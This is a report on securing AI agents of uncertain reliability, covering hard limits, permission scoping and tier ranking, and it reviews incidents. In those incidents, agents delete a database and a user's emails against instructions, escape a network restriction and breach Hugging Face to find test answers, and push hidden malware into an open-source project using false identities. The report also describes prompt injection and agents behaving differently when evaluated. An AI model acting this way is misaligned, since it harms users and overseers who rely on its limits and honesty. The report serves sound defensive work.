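# Security controls, human review and monitoring for AI tools of uncertain reliability

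## Why ordinary security assurance does not fit these tools

An AI tool is any deployed system built on an AI model, from a chat assistant that answers questions to an agent that acts in other software. Organisations use these tools to read documents, decide cases and carry out the decisions, and their security teams have to vouch for the tools as they would for any other system. This is difficult because AI tools make mistakes fairly often, at a rate that is hard to know in advance. Teams can still work with them by using security controls, human review and monitoring to limit the effects of mistakes and catch some of them.

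A security programme is an organisation's ongoing work to protect its systems and data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides this work into six functions in its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists them as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In practice, a team identifies the organisation's systems and data, sets controls on them (such as who may log in and what each account may do), watches for signs of trouble and responds to them. A draft NIST security handbook for executives (NIST, 2026) follows the same framework and also covers configuration management, which means recording which version of each system is running and approving changes to it.

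Security assurance is work, such as testing, code review and audits of settings, that gives people grounds to believe a system will behave as intended. It usually assumes that the same input gives the same result, so that a test passed today is evidence about tomorrow, and that test results remain valid for a given version, so that a team needs to repeat the work only when someone changes the system. Neither assumption is strictly true of ordinary software, because timing faults and full disks can make a program give different results for the same input. But engineers can generally trace these exceptions and fix them as defects.

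### An agent that grants access

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to handle 2,000 staff access requests a week. An agent is an AI tool that chooses its own steps and takes actions through other software. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes an agent's usual parts as a large language model (LLM), which interprets the situation and decides what to do, and external tools, data sources, memory and planning steps. The company's agent reads each request and looks up the person's job and the company's access rules. It can then grant access, refuse it or ask for more information.

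The agent's failure rate is the share of cases in which its result or action is wrong according to a test written beforehand. For the company, such a test might be a list of the roles each job carries. At 2,000 requests a week, each percentage point in the failure rate means 20 wrong decisions a week.

Most of those would be ordinary errors, which are wrong decisions on standard roles, such as giving a salesperson the finance team's read-only folder. Someone can reverse such an error once they notice it. The company separately counts severe failures, whose harm is large or cannot be undone. Here, a severe failure means granting administrator rights to the wrong person, who could then copy data, create more accounts or delete the records of having done so. A single failure rate would hide the difference, because a week with 20 wrong standard roles and a week with 19 wrong standard roles and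 one wrong grant of administrator rights both have a rate of 1%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps severity out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average score.

### Four ways in which failures vary

Much of the measured evidence on how agents vary comes from that study. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two sets of tasks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers used only the 26 airline tasks whose answers other researchers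 had verified.

Failures are concentrated in certain kinds of case. With every model tested on τ-bench, agents most often broke the rule on correct amounts, by charging or refunding the wrong sum. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased instructions without changing their meaning, success rates fell for many models, by considerably different amounts. The same models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as an error returned by another program they had called. A tester of ordinary software would expect nearly the reverse. The company's agent could be right on nearly every request from new joiners and often wrong on requests from people who hold two posts at once, so its average failure rate would not describe either group.

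According to the joint guidance, this is partly because developers typically train LLMs to produce text resembling material that people rated highly. This training does not teach a model to detect when it lacks the information to answer a question, so an agent can give a plausible answer that has no basis.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and the results differed from run to run. This happened even when they set the model's "temperature" to zero, which switches off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next word. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not offer this setting, so the researchers left those on the provider's defaults. Consistency of outcome was low for all 15 models, and agents that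 could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes an audit trail harder to check against an expected pattern.

For the company, this means the agent may correctly refuse an access request in a test but grant it when the same person submits it again. How large this effect would be for this agent is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, with one surrounding program for each, and they suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. An agent with three permitted answers may well be more consistent than one browsing the web. To find out, the company would have to run each of its own test cases more than once.

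An AI tool can change because its provider has replaced the underlying model, even if the company has altered nothing. A newer model is usually more accurate, but its other properties do not reliably improve. Over 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rate better than before. On GAIA, however, that confidence had become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the most recent models it had become worse. If the company sends requests to a person whenever the agent reports low confidence, a model upgrade could make the agent more accurate overall but make this arrangement less useful. Tests run before the upgrade would not reveal either change.

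**When an attacker shapes the input.** In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the tool reads to make the tool follow the attacker's instructions. An LLM receives its instructions and data in the same stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The joint guidance gives the example of an email-monitoring agent that downloads malware after reading instructions an attacker put in a phishing message. At the invented company, an attacker might write in the "reason for request" field that the head of IT has already approved administrator rights.

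Attacks make test results a worse guide to performance in use than the other kinds of variation do. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is an average over whatever staff happen to send. An attacker looks for requests that make the tool fail, can try many wordings, and can reuse a successful one until somebody notices. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their experiment, so their results don't show how often an agent would fail under attack. Even the terminology is still in draft. In November 2026, NIST (2026) opened a taxonomy of attacks on agent systems for comment until 18 December.

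LLM-based agents may change their behaviour while they are being evaluated, according to ASD's ACSC and its partners. The agencies also say that many existing evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that such gaps make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible", but give no measurements to support this.

### What carries over from ordinary security

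AI tools are still software, so these differences are arguably a matter of degree. The agencies partly agree. They advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, since AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as everything else and face many of the same threats. NIST similarly writes, in slides for its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), that the controls for AI systems "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software".

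In a later report on AI incidents, however, NIST wrote that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI (quoted in MeriTalk, *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). This is partly because a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output or an unintended action. The report followed a May 2026 workshop where more than 400 participants discussed how organisations should manage AI incidents, and NIST published the findings in November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST is considering two separate parts for its revised incident guidance, one on cyber security incidents and one on misuse, malfunction and other unintended behaviour.

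A control that restricts what an account can do works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent is using the account. But passing a test does not establish that an agent will behave as intended in use, and looking for an intruder can miss the agent's own mistakes. If the company's agent makes the wrong person an administrator, there may be no stolen password or flaw in the code, and the log will show a valid grant by an authorised account.

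### The joint guidance of May 2026

The guidance is the closest thing to an agreed government position on agents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). Six agencies from five countries are behind it: CISA, the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

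The agencies conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk ahead of gains in efficiency. The team therefore assumes that the system will sometimes misbehave and arranges the deployment so that the organisation can bear the consequences, whereas ordinary assurance first establishes that the system behaves and then deploys it. For the invented company, the efficient choice would be to let the agent settle all 2,000 requests alone. On the agencies' premise, the company gives up some of that speed wherever a wrong decision would spread or could not be undone.

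The agencies therefore advise confining agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and having system designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. On a strict reading, the company's agent already breaks the first recommendation, because administrator rights are plainly sensitive. The guidance rests on expert judgement. It illustrates the risks with hypothetical scenarios and does not estimate how often they occur or how much a given control would reduce them.

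### Where NIST's documents stand

NIST has two projects that would give security teams more detailed material, but as of mid-November 2026 it has finished neither. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", so the newest pages use different names for the projects than the drafts do.

The first project is the Cyber AI Profile, now the Cyber SI Profile, which applies the CSF to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to publish an initial public draft during 2026. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. One open question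 is how to cover agents. Commenters asked for more on them, and at a working session in May NIST discussed whether to give agents their own section, treat them under every outcome in the framework, or add them only where they matter most.

The second project is a set of control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls tailored from a general catalogue for a particular use. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists none. So far NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline for predictive AI, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), in January 2026. In the plan that NIST showed in May, the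 volume on agents comes last, after those on predictive AI, generative AI and AI developers, so an organisation deploying an agent now cannot wait for it.

The six agencies' joint guidance does not give a failure rate above which an organisation should not deploy an agent. Neither of NIST's two projects has a finished text that could supply one, and its method for the overlays depends on an organisation already having a risk strategy "with explicit risk tolerance". Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They suggest that organisations could likewise require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot phase, but each organisation would have to choose the values. The invented company therefore has to set its own limits, with one figure for wrong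 decisions on standard roles and a far stricter one for administrator rights.

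## What incidents show about failed and missing controls

The joint guidance includes hypothetical scenarios, but there are also real incidents to learn from. For six of them, between December 2025 and July 2026, the people involved or the press have published enough detail to work out roughly which permission allowed a harmful action and where review was missing. Four happened while people were using an AI tool for everyday work. The other two began as tests of how well AI models can hack.

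### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database, which customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

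To do this, the agent looked for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands to another program. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API, the interface that receives commands from programs, deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for anyone to step in.

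According to Crane, both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent to avoid destructive actions. These were advisory checks, meaning instructions or model judgements that make a bad action less likely but cannot rule it out. A hard limit, by contrast, is a restriction that software outside the model enforces whatever the model decides. The rule the agent quoted afterwards barred only destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so deleting a storage volume arguably fell outside its wording.

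That quotation comes from what Crane calls the agent's confession, a list of the rules it had broken, written when he asked for an explanation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some come from the chatbot itself. An LLM writes such an explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The command and the token, both confirmed by Railway, are much better evidence.

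Railway and Crane disagree about token permissions and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though he conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make this option obvious. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that the command had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters.

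Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware also reported. The lasting loss was much smaller than Crane's post suggests, because he wrote it before the recovery. But for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

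### An instruction that dropped out

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had lost email while trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's computer, on her own account. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026), a software developer's weblog, reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the exchange.

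This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, TechBriefly (2026) reported. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue wrote that compaction lost her original instruction. The agent then began deleting email in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent four messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything", but the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails.

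The requirement for Yue's approval was an instruction in the conversation, and the software could run the delete command without her approval. Her messages telling the agent to stop went into the same conversation, so they also depended on the model to act on them. The task required only read access, and limiting the agent to that would have prevented it from deleting anything even if it lost the instruction.

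The weeks of good behaviour were evidence of reliability only on a small inbox. The larger inbox triggered compaction, which had apparently never happened during the trial. The invented company could make the same mistake if it tested its access-request agent on short requests and then gave it cases with long histories.

### A disputed outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times linked the outage to Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, citing four unnamed people and an unpublished internal AWS report. A source quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment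 it was working on.

Several people would normally have had to approve a change of that size. *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a summary of Financial Times coverage by the minor outlet Cord Cutters News, reports that Kiro worked with the permissions of the engineer in charge. Those permissions were wider than intended, so the deletion went ahead without the usual sign-off.

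Amazon rejects the story's emphasis and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", arguing that the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving Kiro, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Gizmodo notes that the earlier event reportedly touched no customer-facing AWS service, so they may disagree partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

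The two sides disagree more about blame than about what went wrong. In both versions, an account had more access than it should have had. Amazon is right that a script or a person could have misused that access, but somebody has to write a script that deletes an environment, whereas an agent can take that step on its own while working on something else. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems, which would have been a sensible fix whichever side is right about the cause.

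### Wrong advice that people followed

Amazon later responded to reports about outages on its shopping site, saying that AI-written code had caused none of them and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error, but added that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

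A similar incident at Meta in March 2026 had more serious results. The Information reported it from internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

The answer was wrong, and an employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to Futurism. Meta classed this as a "SEV1" incident, the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. The spokesperson also said that the agent had only answered a question, and that the employee knew from a disclaimer that the answer came from a bot. By this account, the employee should have known better or made other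 checks.

If Meta's description is accurate, tighter technical permissions for the agent would have made little difference, because the agent could post to a forum and the harmful change went through an employee's own access. A person could have caught the mistake before the answer appeared or before anyone used it. The agent bypassed the first check, and Meta had only an advisory disclaimer for readers as the second.

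This matters for organisations that plan to make a tool safe by limiting it to advice. Suppose the invented company's agent only recommended decisions and a help-desk employee carried them out. The agent would not need the power to grant administrator rights, but an employee who trusted a wrong recommendation could still grant them.

### Two tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an internal intermediary, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that intermediary and used it to reach the internet. They then used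 stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they looked for the answers to the test.

OpenAI reports that its security team noticed unusual activity, and that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach's later *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists five customer datasets, an internal database and a small set of source-code repositories, and says the intrusion into Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on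 any day of the week.

The restriction on network access was a hard limit, and the models got past it. A hard limit works without the model's cooperation, but it depends on the software that enforces it, which can have flaws. This is a reason to have more than one limit and to watch for signs that one has failed. OpenAI's models put effort into finding such flaws on a task that asked for advanced exploitation, which an agent processing access requests presumably would not do.

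The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident later that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had again turned off the developers' filters and had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

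In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to myNetwork, an open-source network scanning program. The agent created false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the project, had spotted the code first and posted a warning that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him. It also posed, under a second false name, as a German engineer who had checked the change independently. The replies "made me second-guess", Demir told Reuters in a story carried by Carrier Management (2026). He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help examine it,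 and confirmed that it contained malware. The maintainer closed the request on security grounds.

Review worked here partly because the agent could propose a change but a maintainer had to accept it. That made acceptance a review point, where a person must decide before the work continues. SC Media reports that the agent also tried to steal login details so that it could accept the change itself. Review also worked because Demir tested the code when the argument had left him unsure. Two commenters who appeared to agree with each other had nearly persuaded him otherwise.

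Luck also played a part. Demir happened to be looking for projects that might need help, partly to raise his own profile. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

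### The causes compared

| Incident | What let the action through | Review | What ended it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | A role with more access than intended | Usual sign-off reportedly bypassed | Not given in Amazon's statement | One service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Power to delete, for a task that needed only reading | Owner's approval, required only by an instruction | The owner reached the computer | Reportedly more than 200 emails |
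| Meta, March 2026 | Agent could post without approval; an employee's own access did the rest | Nobody approved the post; the advice went unchecked | Exposure ended after almost two hours | Sensitive data open to unauthorised staff; Meta reports no mishandling |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Account-wide token in an unrelated file; immediate deletion by API | None | Nothing; the agent finished | Over 30 hours of disruption; data recovered |
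| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Flaw in the software restricting network access; stolen credentials | Security teams noticed only after the agents had broken out | Hugging Face's security team | Some datasets and credentials exposed |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open internet access | An outsider's warning and the maintainer's refusal | The refusal; AISI then stopped all runs | No harm found |

The most common cause of these incidents is access wider than the task requires. It appears at AWS and PocketOS and in Yue's inbox. AISI's case is similar, because its agents had an open internet connection but needed it only to download tools. At PocketOS, nobody had given the agent the token it used for its task. A security team therefore has to list any credential the agent can find on the machines it works on, as well as the permissions the team has assigned. At the invented company, an administrator's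 token left in a shared folder could let the agent do far more than its own account allows.

Instructions were the main barrier in the OpenClaw and PocketOS cases. AISI had given no instruction, and writes that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive real people. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, "are advisory, not enforcing". The OpenClaw case supports this conclusion more clearly than Crane's own case does, because Yue's instruction covered exactly the action that followed.

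Only the PocketOS incident clearly shows the danger of immediate deletion and of backups that the same command can delete, so neither can be called a repeated pattern. The evidence from that case is unusually good, though. Railway already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours when a customer requested it through the dashboard, and the customer could undo it during that time. The agent used the API, which had no delay. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. The agent's command did not destroy the off-site copies, which shows the value of keeping backups elsewhere.

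A law-firm article on Mondaq describes the PocketOS case as a set of ordinary governance failures and notes that the missing controls are decades older than AI agents. That is fair, but the article also wrongly calls the deletion command "unauthenticated". Railway checked the token and found it valid. Requiring a token would therefore not have prevented the deletion, but limiting the token to web domains would have.

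### What incidents cannot establish

These incidents don't show how often such failures happen. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times similar tools did similar work without harm, and nobody knows that for public incidents. For example, nobody has counted the companies that keep a powerful token in a stray file and have never lost anything as a result.

The same gap makes it risky to infer causes from what the incidents have in common. If almost every organisation relies on written instructions to restrain its agents, then written instructions will appear in almost every failure, even if they usually work. The case for narrower permissions rests on how the systems work rather than on counting incidents. A server will refuse a delete command from an account without the right to delete, assuming the check itself is sound.

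AISI's incident is an exception because the total number of runs is known. Agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't transfer to ordinary use, because the filters were off and, in some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible by the intended route. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

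Dramatic cases are also more likely to be reported publicly. Most small failures probably go unreported, and a newspaper would be unlikely to hear of the invented company's wrong decisions on standard roles. One small incident did reach the news in August 2026, when an AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. ASD (2026) issued a notice about it.

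Many of the people telling these stories have something at stake. Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. Railway used its reply to recommend its own products for agents, and claimed that with one of them "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that the company had set a goal of 80% weekly use. Their accounts may still be true, but an admission against the speaker's interest, such as Abdelwahab's statement that the API deleted data with no way to undo it, deserves more weight than a claim that shifts blame.

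Incident databases have the same problems because they draw largely on press reports. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss" although Railway recovered the data. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records hundreds of emails deleted from Yue's inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page uses "tried to delete" in its headline. Total losses would therefore differ depending on which database was used.

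Security vendors publish larger numbers. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) of Cyera, which sells AI security products, collected more than 7,200 public reports of AI-related security incidents. Cyera's headline figure is 188 cases where agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That is under 3% of the reports, so the count depends heavily on what the researchers decided to include. The collection may be a useful source of examples, but it gives no rate without the number of agents in use.

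Surveys do have a denominator, but it is the number of organisations. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online. It found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire, according to Claw Times. The alliance's own analysts handled the data. Another vendor, Token Security, paid for a second alliance survey, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which also describes incidents as common.

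The 53% figure doesn't show how often agents exceed their permissions, so Claw Times reads too much into it by calling it an "empirical baseline" for agent security. The invented company, which handles about 104,000 access requests a year, would count among the 53% if its agent exceeded its permissions on one of them. So would a company whose agent did so every day.

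## Ranking deployments by possible harm and setting hard limits

In four of the six incidents, an agent had more access than its task required. To prevent this, a security team first has to find out which AI tools the organisation uses and what each one can do. It can then rank the tools by the harm they could cause and set hard limits where the possible harm is greatest.

### Listing the tools

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, recommends keeping an inventory of every agent, including those still on trial. The inventory should list each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, the actions it can take and where it can send information. OpenAI sells agents, so its advice on expanding their use deserves some caution.

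For the invented company's agent, the entry might name the head of IT support as owner. The data would be staff job records and the company's access rules, and the actions would be granting access, refusing it and asking for more information. The destinations would be the access system and the requester's inbox. The inbox is easy to overlook, but the agent could use it to send a requester details from someone else's record.

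Each deployment needs its own entry, even if several use the same product. An agent with read-only credentials in a test environment carries a different risk from the same agent with credentials for live systems, as Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in a working draft, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. They propose recording the model version, connected tools, credentials and operating environment for each deployment.

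Tools that staff adopted without asking are harder to list. An employee can connect a chat assistant to a work mailbox, or run a coding agent on a laptop, without involving the IT department. The team can look for such tools in network logs, expense claims and the lists of outside applications that staff have given access to their accounts. It can also ask staff, who will probably answer more openly if the team offers an approved alternative instead of a reprimand.

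ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and having systems deny access to any agent or key not in it. They also advise regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. These measures catch an unlisted agent when it tries to enter a system the organisation controls, but they do not stop an employee from pasting a customer list into a public chatbot.

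Large organisations may have too many agents to list by hand. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform. They propose that such platforms use software to enforce an upper limit on what any agent built there can do. They would label an agent "unprofiled" if nobody has specified its limits or what happens when it cannot continue. The organisation would then have to specify what is missing, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

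### Ranking by the worst completed effect

OpenAI suggests three measures for comparing deployments. An agent's reachable surface is the systems and data it can access, the actions it can take there and the places it can send information. Its effective blast radius is the harm it could still cause with the controls enforced. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

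The maximum completed effect is probably the most useful of these for a first ranking, because a team can determine it from permissions and approval steps without knowing how often the agent fails. It can mislead if the team considers only the final action. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. The agent can't send a bad reply by itself, but it has already read the sensitive records and could disclose them through any other outlet it has, such as a web connection.

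The team also needs to ask whether anyone could undo the effect. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, largely by how reversible they are. They rate drafting text for a person as fully reversible, notifying a customer as hard to reverse, and a completed payment as irreversible. They put changes to access permissions near the top of the scale because they consider them irreversible and likely to increase other risks.

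That seems severe for the invented company's standard roles, which an administrator can withdraw in a minute, but withdrawing a role does not make the person forget what they read or delete what they copied. If the agent wrongly gives a salesperson access to a finance folder, the disclosure may be irreversible even after the access is removed. Hsu and colleagues do not rate the reversibility of reading because they leave data leaks out of scope. OpenAI counts disclosure among the effects that an organisation cannot always undo, which is the safer assumption for a security team.

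The company could sort its tools into three tiers on this basis. The tiers and examples below are invented.

| Tier | Worst effect before another decision | Can anyone undo it? | Example | Minimum limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A poor draft or suggestion based on non-sensitive data | Yes, by discarding it | Assistant that drafts help-desk articles | No power to change anything; approved destinations only |
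| Medium | A wrong change in one system, or limited exposure of internal data | Mostly, if someone notices in time | Agent that can grant only standard roles | Narrow, short-lived credentials; a cap on the number of changes; logs the agent cannot alter |
| High | A payment, loss or disclosure of sensitive data, an outage, or a new administrator | No, or only at great cost | Agent that can also grant administrator roles | The affected system blocks the action or requires a person's decision |

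A tool belongs in the tier that matches the worst harm it could do, even if it is nearly always harmless. This crude rule will put some very reliable tools in the high tier, but the team usually has no trustworthy failure rate to use instead when it first ranks a tool. Low-tier tools also need some care, because people can act on bad suggestions, as an employee did in the Meta incident.

A tool's tier can change without anyone at the company deciding to change it. OpenAI gives the example of an update that lets a read-only connector, the software that links an agent to another service, write data as well. It recommends blocking such new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

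Several low-ranked agents can also be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of a company's different agents may combine. For example, one agent might retrieve account details, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it, although none could do all three. The team should therefore rank agents as a group if they pass work to each other.

### What each hard limit does and costs

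A hard limit can move a tool to a lower tier without making its model any more reliable. Each limit has a drawback, usually blocked work or added maintenance.

A short-lived, task-scoped credential gives an agent only the access it needs for one task and expires soon afterwards. A service outside the model checks who requested the task and issues a key for a particular system and action. OpenAI advises keeping keys out of the agent's context (the text the model works from) so that the model never handles them directly.

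*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. With a common type of broad access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every project its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs only two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that project would be much safer, but the user's next task might be to fix some code, which requires permission to write.

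Narrow credentials lead to more requests for extra access, which people may grant without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, although some of those approvals were presumably correct.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of narrower permissions. The study used task descriptions for an imaginary company with six departments. Each description was labelled with the permissions the task needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and compared each method with giving an agent all 15. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions reduced the weighted total by 27.9%. Adding a small language model that read each task and predicted which permissions the task needed raised the reduction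 to 84.4%.

However, the added model withheld at least one necessary permission in about a fifth of the 100 test tasks. Those tasks would have failed or gone to a person. Noyan had decided beforehand that the share should be below 10% for practical use. The 84.4% figure also counts permissions the model wrongly withheld, so it overstates the useful reduction. An attacker who can influence the task description may also be able to get the model to grant more permissions. Only the department's ceiling is a hard limit, because any tighter restriction depends on the model choosing correctly.

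The invented company would not need such a model, because its agent does the same job 2,000 times a week. For each request, a simple service could issue a key that works only for the person named in the request and only for standard roles. Text planted in one request could not then change another person's access. The company would have to build and maintain this service, and the agent would stop working whenever the service was down.

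**Separating test and live systems.** An agent working on a test copy cannot damage live data if no shared account, key or network connection gives it access to the live system. The PocketOS deletion began in a test environment, but a token the agent could reach also worked on live data. Separation costs money because the company must run a second system and keep it similar to the first. Test data also tends to be smaller and tidier than real data, so the agent may behave differently once it goes live.

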